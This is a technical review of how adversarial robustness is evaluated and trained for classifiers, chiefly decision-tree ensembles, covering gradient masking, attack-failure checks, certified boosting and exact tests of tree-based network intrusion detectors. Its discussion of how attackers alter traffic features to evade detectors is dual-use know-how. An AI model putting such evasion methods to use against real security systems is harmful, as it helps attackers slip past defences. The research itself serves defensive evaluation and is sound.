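### Standard suites and planted examples

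Evaluators have since made gradient-free attacks part of routine testing. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Three follow gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's scores. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that the suite lowered the estimated robust accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by over 10 percentage points. The three gradient attacks do nothing against a decision tree, so the result for a tree depends on Square Attack alone.

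Sometimes an attack performs poorly because of how it was implemented. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a benchmark of 102 gradient-based attack implementations. They score each by how close its results come to the best that any tested attack achieved on the same model. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26 per cent in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An evaluator who used the weaker implementation could have overestimated a defence's robustness.

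A direct way to find out whether an attack works is to give it an adversarial example to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build a classifier with a known weak spot for each test image:

1. They take random points well inside the budget and other random points exactly at its edge.
2. They run all the points through the defended network, except for its last layer, to get their features.
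3. They train a new last layer to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, they skip the image.
4. They run the original attack on this new classifier and record whether it finds a point with the other label.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The difficulty of the task varies, and it is measured by giving a purely random attack about the same number of tries. If random guessing succeeds on nearly every image, passing the test is little evidence that an attack is strong.

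The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. A failure means that the evaluation gives no reason to think the defence is strong, but it doesn't show that the defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to a mistake in a proof, which doesn't make the theorem false.

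The test works with any type of attack, and Zimmermann and colleagues think a version for k-nearest neighbours is conceivable. With k = 1, an evaluator could store one extra example of another class within the perturbation budget of each test input. In a tree, one extra split near the input would be enough. FGSM would miss all of these planted examples, so the test would correctly show that FGSM cannot work on these models.

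*Indicators of Attack Failure* takes a different approach and monitors the attack while it runs. It defines six yes-or-no indicators for each input:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error.
- The loss varies strongly among random points very close to the input.
- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that wasn't one.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
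- The result fools the substitute model but not the target.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The third problem is a plain programming mistake, and it affected the versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries.

On a tree, the zero-gradient indicator would be positive at almost every input, whether or not the tree is robust, so it shows only that the attack is unsuitable. The recommended fix is to use BPDA or another smooth approximation of the tree. After that, the most useful indicator is whether adversarial examples fool the approximation but not the tree, because this shows that the two differ too much.

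### Saturated outputs in ballot classifiers

Recent studies that apply these checks show how much judgement they still require. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify bubbles on a ballot paper as filled or empty. An attacker who controlled the printing could try to add a faint pattern that makes an empty bubble count as filled. None of the networks had a defence, but some resisted standard attacks even when the attacks had an unlimited budget.

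The cause was rounding. A network's last layer produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. For one filled bubble the scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities, which here was exactly zero. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

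Mahmood and colleagues replaced the loss with the difference between the two raw scores, which does not level off. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20 networks trained on two sets of images and attacked with APGD. Set B contains only clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and set C adds marks that are hard to judge.

| Budget, of 255 grey levels | Set B: usual loss | Set B: raw scores | Set C: usual loss | Set C: raw scores |
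|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 16 | 100 | 99.5 | 64.7 | 0 |
| 64 | 100 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 0 |
| 255 | 100 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |

Both networks show signs of masking when attacked with the usual loss. The network trained on set B keeps 100 per cent accuracy under an unlimited budget, and the accuracy of the one trained on set C rises as the budget grows from 4 to 16. But under the repaired attack at a budget of 16, the network trained on set B keeps nearly all of its accuracy, while the one trained on set C has no robustness. So a sign of masking shows that the attack is unreliable, but not whether the classifier is robust.

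The repair was simple because the networks' underlying scores were still smooth. A decision tree's scores change only in jumps, so changing the loss cannot produce a nonzero gradient.

### Noise in place of gradients

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild a photograph before classifying it. One compression model, Hyperprior, seemed almost immune to attack. After 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 77.84 per cent, compared with 79.20 per cent on unchanged photographs.

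They then replaced the gradient that came back through Hyperprior with random numbers and ran the attack again. Accuracy was 76.58 per cent, so the real gradient was no more useful than noise. When they trained a smooth network to imitate Hyperprior and used it for BPDA, accuracy fell to 0.98 per cent, even at a budget of 4/255.

This control also works for attacks on smoothed trees. An evaluator can replace the smoothed version's gradient with random signs, and if the success rate stays the same, the smoothing has not helped the attack. The earlier comparison of NES with random changes on a random forest worked similarly.

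Räber and colleagues argue that another kind of compression, which fills in realistic detail, gives robustness that isn't due to masking. At a budget of 4/255, attacks on their main example, CRDR, did better with the real gradients than with BPDA using an imitation network, which is some evidence that the real gradients are informative. They also argue that CRDR's accuracy at small budgets is likely to be real because the defence fails at large ones. That doesn't follow, because an attack can succeed with a large budget and still miss adversarial examples close to the input.

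Stopping an attack too early can make a defence look much more robust than it is. In the paper's own tests at 4/255, CRDR's accuracy was 36.1 per cent after 10 steps of PGD, 20.8 after 100 and 19.2 after 400. Most of the paper's comparisons used 10 steps. After 400 steps, the more realistic version of CRDR was still more accurate than the less realistic one, at 19.2 per cent compared with 7.7, so realism does make the attack harder. It is unknown how much of the 19.2 per cent would survive a better attack.

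### A stronger attack that does less damage

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked a spiking neural network that finds objects in photographs. Its units send a signal only when their stored charge passes a threshold, so it has hard cuts like a decision tree, and training it requires an artificial gradient. A 10-step PGD attack cut its accuracy score by 92.0 per cent, but a stronger 100-step APGD attack cut it by only 89.4 per cent, which suggests gradient masking.

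Kang and Baek give three arguments against that reading. Adversarial examples made on other models had no effect on the detector, whereas masking often lets transfer attacks beat white-box ones. An attack aimed at the stored charges strengthened PGD slightly on this detector and had no effect on three others. More attack steps removed more of the detector's output boxes, as expected when the gradient works.

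The last argument is the most convincing, because the attack was designed to lower the detector's confidence in its boxes and did not target the accuracy score directly. On the measure closest to that goal, the stronger attack removed 89.0 per cent of the boxes, while the weaker one removed 29.0 per cent. The gap between the accuracy scores after the two attacks, 0.042 and 0.056, is also small, given that the score on unchanged images varied by up to 0.03 between runs.

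The transfer result is weaker evidence, since transfer attacks often fail simply because the models differ. One of the five signs is present in the data. As the budget for the 10-step attack grew from 2/255 to 4/255 and 8/255, the share of boxes removed fell from 75.4 to 72.2 and then to 29.0 per cent. Kang and Baek interpret this as a change in how the detector fails, from losing boxes to misplacing them. But an attack designed to remove boxes should not remove fewer of them with a larger budget, so the 10-step attack was at least badly optimised. Kang and Baek did not try query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack suite. The detector is not robust in any case, because every white-box attack they report at 8/255 destroyed most of its accuracy.

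### When every sign is absent

The signs come from comparing attacks with one another, so they reveal nothing if all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier has ten features and a smooth score that falls as their average falls. The classifier returns "low" if the average is at or below 0.50 or if all ten features are between 0.703 and 0.704, and "high" otherwise. Every feature of the input is 0.72, and the budget is 0.05.

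FGSM lowers every feature to 0.67, where the label is still "high". PGD with steps of 0.01 goes from 0.71 to 0.70, jumps over the pocket, and ends in the same place as FGSM. A label-only attack that starts with every feature at 0.40 follows the main boundary and returns a distance of 0.22. A random point within the budget lands in the pocket with probability about 10⁻²⁰. The gradient-based attacks succeed if the budget is raised to 0.22 or removed. None of the five signs appears, even though there is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.016.

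Real defences have passed the standard checks and then lost accuracy to a new attack. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It exploits a form of masking in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the attack in a poor direction. *Indicators of Attack Failure* warns against concluding that a model is robust when no indicator is positive. It compares the indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

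Exact search would find the pocket if the classifier were a tree ensemble, because the pocket's edges would be thresholds in the trees. But even a proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has a bug. Talluri also cites *SoundnessBench*, which revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

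## Trees trained to be robust

Most of the tree ensembles measured so far were trained in the ordinary way, without considering an attacker. Several methods instead train trees to withstand small changes to the input. The resulting trees still have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but their minimum adversarial distances are often several times as large as those of ordinarily trained trees.

### Why ordinary splits are fragile

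Ordinary training builds a tree from the root down. At each node it tries every feature and many thresholds, and keeps the split that best separates the classes. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity. For a group of examples in which a share p belongs to one class and the rest to another, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)².

Impurity is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mixture of two classes. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of examples in each. A lower score is better.

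This score depends only on which examples go left and which go right. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* points out that most training methods ignore the distances between examples. The threshold usually goes halfway between two neighbouring values, and in a large data set neighbouring values are close together. If 1,000 examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 100 lie within 0.05 of a threshold at 0.50, and an attacker who can change values by up to 0.05 can push any of them across.

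### The max-min split rule

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* proposes judging each split by the worst score an attacker could give it. For a threshold η and a budget ε, only examples with feature values between η − ε and η + ε can change sides. The robust score is the worst score over all ways of assigning those examples to the two sides, and training chooses the split with the best robust score. Higher scores mean better separation in the paper, so this is a max-min problem in which training maximises the score that the attacker minimises.

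Suppose ten training examples each have one feature. The class A examples are at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.58, the class B examples are at 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.90 and 0.95, and the budget is 0.05.

| Threshold | Correct, unchanged | Examples within 0.05 | Correct under attack | Impurity, unchanged | Impurity, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 10 of 10 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.476 |
| 0.415 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

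Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.59, which separates the classes perfectly. But an attacker can move the A at 0.58 to the right of that threshold and the Bs at 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62 to the left, which leaves both sides badly mixed. The max-min rule sets the threshold at 0.415. This misclassifies the A at 0.58, but no example is close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move across it.

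If m examples are close to a threshold, there are 2ᵐ ways to assign them to the two sides, far too many to check at every candidate split. The method for boosted trees therefore checks only four: leave the examples where they are, move them all left, move them all right, or swap their sides. Swapping is the worst case in this example, so the shortcut gives the right answer. In general, the worst case may be an assignment that isn't one of the four.

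The table gives average minimum distances in ℓ∞ from exact search, together with accuracy on unchanged inputs in per cent.

| Model and data | Distance: ordinary | Distance: max-min | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, breast cancer | 0.173 | 0.463 | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| One tree, diabetes | 0.060 | 0.203 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| One tree, radar signals | 0.096 | 0.358 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
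| Boosted, breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Boosted, diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Boosted, RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5 | 88.0 |
| Boosted, digits 2 v 6 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The distance grew in every row, nearly fivefold on the digits. Accuracy fell by 0 to 8.5 points. Some of the robust ensembles also had deeper trees than the ordinary ones (6 levels instead of 4 on the digits), so the split rule wasn't the only difference.

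The label-only attack of Cheng and colleagues would have understated the gain, because it overestimated the distance more for the ordinary ensemble than for the robust one. On the digits, it found average distances of 0.168 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.406 for the robust one, a ratio of 2.4.

### Adversarial boosting

An earlier method changed the training data instead of the split rule. In Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting, each round begins by attacking the ensemble built so far. Symbolic prediction, their fast search, changes up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s. The procedure adds the altered images, with their correct labels, to the originals and fits the next tree to both. The limit of 28 is the length of the image's diagonal in pixels, and they judged that changing so few pixels would not make a 2 look like a 6 to a person.

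After 1,000 rounds the ensemble had been trained on more than 11 million adversarial examples, though never on more than 24,000 images at once. Its trees needed a depth of 6 instead of 4 to keep the error acceptable. It mislabelled 0.20 per cent of the 1,990 test images, compared with 0.25 per cent for the ordinary ensemble, a difference of one image.

In ℓ0, the hardened ensemble appeared harder to fool than any other classifier in the comparison, but in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it was easier to fool than the ordinary ensemble. The losses are better established than the gain, because the unfinished searches on the hardened ensemble gave only upper bounds on the smallest change that would fool it. An upper bound below the ordinary ensemble's exact distance is enough to prove a loss. A high upper bound in ℓ0 is not enough to prove a gain, because the true distance could be lower.

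There are two explanations for the losses. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* notes that boosting never revises a finished tree, so the fragile trees from early rounds stay in the ensemble, and adversarial examples generated later affect only the training of later trees. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, attribute the losses more to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. An ℓ0 attacker can change each chosen pixel by any amount, so training against one does not favour thresholds far from the data.

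Later results support the mismatch explanation. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) repeated adversarial boosting with ℓ∞ examples made by the Cube attack. On the same two digits, at a budget of 0.3, the share of test images an optimal attacker could get misclassified fell from 89.6 to 15.1 per cent. The early trees may still account for some of the remaining errors, since methods that make every tree robust from the first round did better.

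### Certified boosting

Adversarial training reduces the error on the adversarial examples its attack finds, but not on those a weak attack misses. Andriushchenko and Hein's method reduces the worst-case error, or an upper bound on it.

For trees with one split each, the training procedure finds the exact worst total by treating each feature separately, then chooses the next split to minimise the loss at that total.

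Suppose an input's total is 1.5, its correct label needs a positive total, and no permitted change can lower the total. A proposed tree splits a new feature at 0.50, adding 1 above the threshold and subtracting 1 at or below it. The input's value for that feature is 0.52, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.05. Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the total, which starts at 0.22. Ordinary boosting calculates the new loss on the unchanged input, where the tree raises the total to 2.5 and cuts the loss to 0.08. Certified boosting calculates it for an attacker who pushes the input across the threshold, which lowers the total to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.61. The tree is then worth adding only if it reduces the loss enough on other inputs.

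Once the feature and threshold are fixed, the worst-case loss is a convex function of the two leaf values, so a simple search finds the best pair. The procedure tries thresholds just out of reach of each example and, where several tie, takes the middle one. In the ten-example data set, every threshold between 0.30 and 0.53 is out of reach of all the examples, and the middle of that range is 0.415.

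For deeper trees, training uses a bound on the worst case, because exact search over many trees is too slow to repeat at every step. The procedure computes this bound by adding up the worst reachable leaf value from each tree, as in the simplest test for certifying an ensemble. Minimising the bound takes time proportional to the square of the number of training examples, so training is much slower than with XGBoost on large data sets.

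The table compares ordinary boosted trees with certified boosting, using trees of depth at most 4. For each ensemble, it gives the error on unchanged inputs, the exact error under the worst permitted ℓ∞ change, and the quick certificate's upper bound on that error, all in per cent.

| Data and budget | Ordinary: unchanged | Ordinary: exact | Ordinary: bound | Certified: unchanged | Certified: exact | Certified: bound |
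|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7 | 55.2 | 61.7 | 27.3 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 3.4 | 37.6 | 47.1 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Digits 1 v 5, 0.3 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Digits 2 v 6, 0.3 | 0.4 | 89.6 | 100 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sandals v sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
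| Speed limit 100 v roadworks, 8/255 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Speed limits 30 v 70, 8/255 | 14.2 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

FGSM would leave every input unchanged on all of these ensembles. On the digits 2 and 6, the measured error would therefore be 0.4 per cent for the ordinary trees and 0.7 per cent for the robust ones, which would make the ordinary trees look better. The true errors under attack are 89.6 and 3.8 per cent respectively. Non-differentiability cannot explain this difference, because both ensembles are equally non-differentiable. Gradient masking cannot explain it either, because the certificate proves that the robust ensemble classifies at least 95.9 per cent of the images correctly under every permitted change.

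The thresholds explain the difference. More than 80 per cent of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither can cross a threshold between those values. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted all the thresholds and found that almost all of those in their robust ensemble were between 0.3 and 0.7. The ordinary ensemble's thresholds were mostly close to 0 or 1, where a slight change to a black or white pixel is enough to cross them. The Cube-trained ensemble had the same weakness.

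Training also made the certificate more useful. On the ordinary 2-versus-6 ensemble, the quick bound certified no images, although exact search showed that 10.4 per cent were robust. On the robust ensemble, the bound was within 0.3 percentage points of the exact error, probably because training lowered the bound directly, which favours ensembles whose bound is close to the exact error.

Certified boosting had the lowest worst-case error on all eight data sets. The max-min rule did worse, leaving 6.9 per cent of the 2s and 6s vulnerable. Robust training did not always help. On the signs for roadworks and a speed limit of 100, the max-min rule raised the worst-case error from 6.0 to 9.7 per cent, and boosting with Cube examples raised it to 8.4 per cent.

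Deeper trees had a lower worst-case error, even though their bound was looser. On the 2s and 6s, certified ensembles of one-split trees had a worst-case error of about 9 per cent, more than twice that of the depth-4 trees. For the one-split trees, training with the bound gave almost the same results as training with the exact loss and took about a quarter of the time.

### Trees against certified networks

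Researchers have also trained convolutional networks whose robustness can be certified. Andriushchenko and Hein compared their trees with published results for such networks, including those of Gowal et al., Xiao et al. and Croce et al. The next table gives the errors in per cent. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the certificate gives an upper bound.

| Data and budget | Model | Unchanged | Under attack | Certified |
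|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | Network, Gowal | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 |
| | Trees | 2.68 | 12.46 | 12.46 |
| | Network, Xiao | 2.67 | 7.95 | 19.32 |
| Clothing, 0.1 | Trees | 14.15 | 23.17 | 23.17 |
| | Network, Croce | 14.50 | 26.60 | 30.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network, Gowal | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 |
| | Trees | 58.46 | 74.69 | 74.69 |
| | Network, Xiao | 59.55 | 73.22 | 79.73 |

The trees did best on the clothing images, where their certified error was lower even than the network's error under attack. Gowal's network was better on both the digits and the photographs, by every measure. The trees have a lower certified error on the digits than Xiao's network, but that network's true error could be anywhere between 7.95 and 19.32 per cent, so it may still be more robust. The trees' true error is known more precisely, because their error under attack and their certified error are the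 same to two decimal places.

Neither approach produced a useful classifier for the photographs. The trees guaranteed a correct label for only about a quarter of the images, and Gowal's network for about a third. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that certified training at large budgets restricts networks so heavily that they do no better than trees that look at individual pixel values. They add that their method is mainly meant for tabular data, where there were no established results from certified networks to compare with.

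### GROOT and faster training

Single trees don't need the shortcut of trying only four assignments, because Vos and Verwer showed that the worst Gini impurity can be calculated with a formula. A split is useless when both sides have the same mixture of classes, so the attacker does the most damage by making the two mixtures as similar as possible. In the ten-example data set, an attacker who wants equal numbers of As and Bs to the left of 0.59 starts with four As there that cannot be moved. Only three Bs are within reach, so the attacker moves all three to the left and the A at 0.58 to the right. The calculation takes the same time however many examples lie near the threshold.

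The GROOT algorithm also lets the user set a separate limit on how far an attacker can change each feature, and allow changes in only one direction. The user can restrict the attack to one class, which suits problems like spam detection, where only spammers have a reason to disguise themselves. An older method, TREANT, is more flexible about what the attacker may do, but it runs an iterative solver for each split, as *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains. GROOT was about a hundred times as fast as TREANT.

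Vos and Verwer compared single trees of depth 4 on 14 data sets at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and scored each tree exactly. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack for six of the data sets.

| Data | Ordinary | Max-min | GROOT | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Spam | 34.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Parkinson's disease | 17.4 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Sonar | 4.9 | 33.6 | 43.2 | 50.0 |
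| Banknotes | 93.0 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Blood donors | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 |

Averaged over all 14 data sets, GROOT and TREANT improved on ordinary trees by about 21 points, but the gain depended heavily on the data. On the banknotes and the blood donors, shown in the last two rows, an ordinary tree was already about as robust as the others. Vos and Verwer attribute the blood-donor result to useful features whose values lie far apart. But about 76 per cent of the donors belong to one class, so a tree that put every donor in that class would score nearly as well under attack.

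### What robust training costs

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight training methods on six data sets and timed training and exact verification. They tuned every method, including the ordinary ones, for accuracy with and without an attack. The table gives median results for the data sets on payment fraud and personal income.

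| Method | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: under attack | Fraud: training time | Income: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 s | 0.84 |
| Ordinary boosting | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s | 0.81 |
| GROOT forest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s | 0.84 |
| Max-min forest | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s | 0.85 |
| Max-min boosting | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s | 0.85 |
| Certified boosting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 47 min | 0.85 |

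On the fraud data, changing each feature by 0.00015 ruined the ordinary models' accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues chose that amount because it fooled an ordinary forest on about a tenth of the inputs it classified correctly, but in the final comparison it fooled the forest on nearly nine tenths. The size of the gap on this data set is therefore uncertain. They also warn that a model can gain robustness by mostly predicting the more common class. Certified boosting had the same accuracy with and without the attack, as would a model that always predicted one label.

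Robust forests were quick to train but took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Certified boosting usually took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. GROOT forests took about as long to verify as ordinary forests.

Rajhans and Khawarev tried a simpler method in 2026. They used Square Attack to make adversarial examples, added one to the training data for every four original examples, and retrained the model. On network traffic, this raised the random forest's average accuracy under Square Attack from 0.184 to 0.340, but accuracy at the largest budget, 0.3, was still only 0.07. They suggest that such training makes a boosted ensemble divide the input space more smoothly. That would be a real gain, but testing with the same attack that supplied the training examples cannot distinguish it from adaptation to that attack, whereas exact search or a certificate could.

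Some tree ensembles are robust without special training. The ordinary forest in the income column was as robust as GROOT's, and the ordinary ensembles in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* also passed an exact test.

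## Tree-based network intrusion detectors tested exactly in 2026

A network intrusion detector reads a summary of each connection between two computers and raises an alert if it looks like an attack. In the 2026 preprint *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro trained two tree ensembles for this task, with no protection against adversarial examples, and then used exact search to look for inputs that fooled them. The search found very few, even at a budget where a neural detector missed most of the attacks.

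### The traffic data and the detectors

CIC-IDS2017 contains 40 hours of traffic from a test network, recorded over five days. The program CICFlowMeter turns each connection, or flow, into about 80 numerical features, such as its duration and the sizes of the packets in each direction. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists errors that users found in the original release, including duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows and wrong labels. Zaro used a corrected release and removed another 384,774 flows, nearly all exact duplicates. This left about 1.7 million flows with 82 features each.

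The corrected data still differs from what a working network would record. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) notes that even the repaired CICFlowMeter lacks an active timeout, the standard rule for closing the record of a long-running flow.

Zaro trained a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost ensemble of 300 trees, a convolutional network and a small transformer. Each scores a flow, and Zaro set the alert threshold so that about 1 per cent of harmless flows would exceed it. All four detected at least 99.9 per cent of unaltered attack flows. The results below are the share of attack flows that a detector still catches after the attacker alters them, averaged over five training runs.

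### What the attacker may change

The attacker can change 42 of the 82 features. Zaro chose them on the rule that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers. The 42 include the sizes and timing of the client's packets and the duration of the flow. The 40 fixed features include the server's responses, the protocol and the counts of TCP flags, which are markers used to manage a connection.

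The budget ε applies to transformed features. Zaro takes the logarithm of 1 + |x|, keeps the sign of x, and divides the result by its standard deviation σ. A change of ε therefore multiplies or divides 1 + |x| by e^(εσ). For the median feature, this factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. If a client sent 1,000 bytes and the byte count has a typical spread, the attacker can choose any value from about 526 to 1,901 bytes at ε = 0.2, and from about 199 to 5,004 at 0.5. Zaro considers the first range plausible for a real attacker and uses the second as a stress test.

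### From random signs to exact search

The tests use more and more information about the detector:

- Random signs move every open feature up or down by the full ε.
- Transferred PGD takes ten gradient steps on a separately trained network, and Zaro tries the results on all four detectors.
- Score queries move one feature at a time by ε and keep the change if the detector's score falls. This attack can step over a split.
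- A threshold search reads the ensemble's splits. For each open feature it tries values just below and just above the thresholds within reach, up to 24 of them.
- Exact search uses the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, which also considers changes to several features at once.

The table gives detection rates in per cent.

| Test | Forest, 0.2 | Forest, 0.5 | XGBoost, 0.2 | XGBoost, 0.5 | Convolutional, 0.2 | Convolutional, 0.5 |
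|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| Transferred PGD | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 75.8 |
| White-box PGD | – | – | – | – | 97.0 | 22.0 |
| Score queries | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.9 | 18.7 |
| Threshold search | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 | – | – |
| Exact search, at least | 99.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | – | – |
| Exact search, at most | 99.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 | – | – |

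The last two rows differ because the solver left 49 flows undecided. For each one, it either ran out of time or returned a solution that did not fool the real ensemble. These flows count as evasions in the lower figure and as robust in the upper one. Each run used up to 200 flows from each of six attack families, which gave the solver about 20,600 problems in total. It found verified evasions in 55 of them and certified about 99.5 per cent as robust.

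The figures for XGBoost at ε = 0.2 conflict. In the threshold search, about 0.3 per cent of flows evaded it, or about 15 flows over the five runs, but exact search certified 100.0 per cent. A heuristic search cannot find adversarial examples where a correct proof rules them out, so the two tests must have used different flows or slightly different limits, or one contains an error. Zaro doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to change the overall result but means the last decimal place isn't reliable.

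### What the transferred attack could have shown

Transferred PGD gave an accurate result for the trees, but a nearly identical one for the more fragile convolutional network. At ε = 0.2, it left the forest at 100.0 per cent and the network at 99.7. Score queries then reduced the network to 90.9 per cent and left the forest at 99.8. An evaluator using only the transferred attack could not have told which detector was more robust.

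On both ensembles, transferred PGD did no better than changes of the same size with random signs, so there was no evidence that the substitute model had helped the attack find a useful direction. Even on the convolutional network, transferred PGD evaded detection on only about 24 per cent of flows at ε = 0.5, compared with 78 per cent for white-box PGD. The evidence that the trees are robust therefore comes from the exact search rather than from the failure of transferred PGD.

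The figures for the neural detectors are only upper bounds on their robustness. Score queries lowered detection more than white-box PGD did on both networks, which is one sign that a gradient-based attack is performing badly. On the transformer at ε = 0.5, detection fell to 66.7 per cent under score queries and 82.4 per cent under white-box PGD. But the score queries ran on a smaller sample with a larger share of botnet and web attacks, the classes on which the neural detectors were least robust, so the sample may explain part of the difference.

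### Why the trees might have held up

Zaro had not expected the trees to do so well. He suggests that many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, but he hasn't verified this.

A low alert threshold may also make a detector harder to evade. Suppose a forest of 100 trees raises an alert when at least 20 vote "attack", and 25 of the trees use only fixed features. If those 25 vote "attack", the alert stays on whatever the attacker does to the other features. If the forest needed 50 votes, the attacker could turn off the alert by changing the votes of 51 of the other 75 trees. Zaro's detectors separated known attacks from harmless traffic almost perfectly, so a threshold that accepts 1 per cent false alarms may well be low enough to keep alerts on in this way.

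Running the exact search again with all 82 features open would test the first explanation, and raising the alert threshold would test the second.

Because the exact search holds some features fixed, its certificate doesn't cover every flow that a real attacker could produce. For example, a client that sends twice as many packets changes the ratio of traffic in the two directions and usually the flag counts, but the search allows neither to change. The certified region also contains many flows that no real connection could produce, but including them doesn't weaken the proof for the possible ones. When Zaro forced the altered flows to obey eight arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration, the score-query results for the trees changed by only 0.1 points.

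The test flows were also very similar to the training flows, because the random split put flows from the same attack session in both sets. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the worst detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 fell from 99.8 per cent to 98.5 per cent for the forest and 98.2 per cent for XGBoost. He did not report an exact search for that split. Robustness to small changes did not extend to new kinds of attack. When Zaro left an attack family out of training, the forest detected an average of 76.2 per cent of that family's flows and XGBoost detected 40.2 per cent.

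### What fixing features does in other studies

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features an attacker can change. The effect of limiting an attacker to those features depends on whether the limit excludes the ones that matter most to the model.

Attacks on a tree ensemble may mostly change only a few features. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) made 10,000 adversarial examples on each of two data sets, digits and web spam. Fewer than a tenth of the features were changed in more than 5 per cent of the examples. Preventing an attacker from changing those few features could make an ensemble much harder to fool, while protecting the same number of other features might make almost no difference.

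Cascioli and colleagues use this pattern to speed up exact search. If a feature is fixed, the outcome of every split on it is known, so they can remove the branch that the input cannot reach. For example, if a tree splits on age at 50 and the person is 55, fixing age leaves only the branch for people over 50. Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also fools the full one. But if the smaller ensemble has none, the full one may still have one that changes a fixed feature, a limit that Zaro's certificates share.

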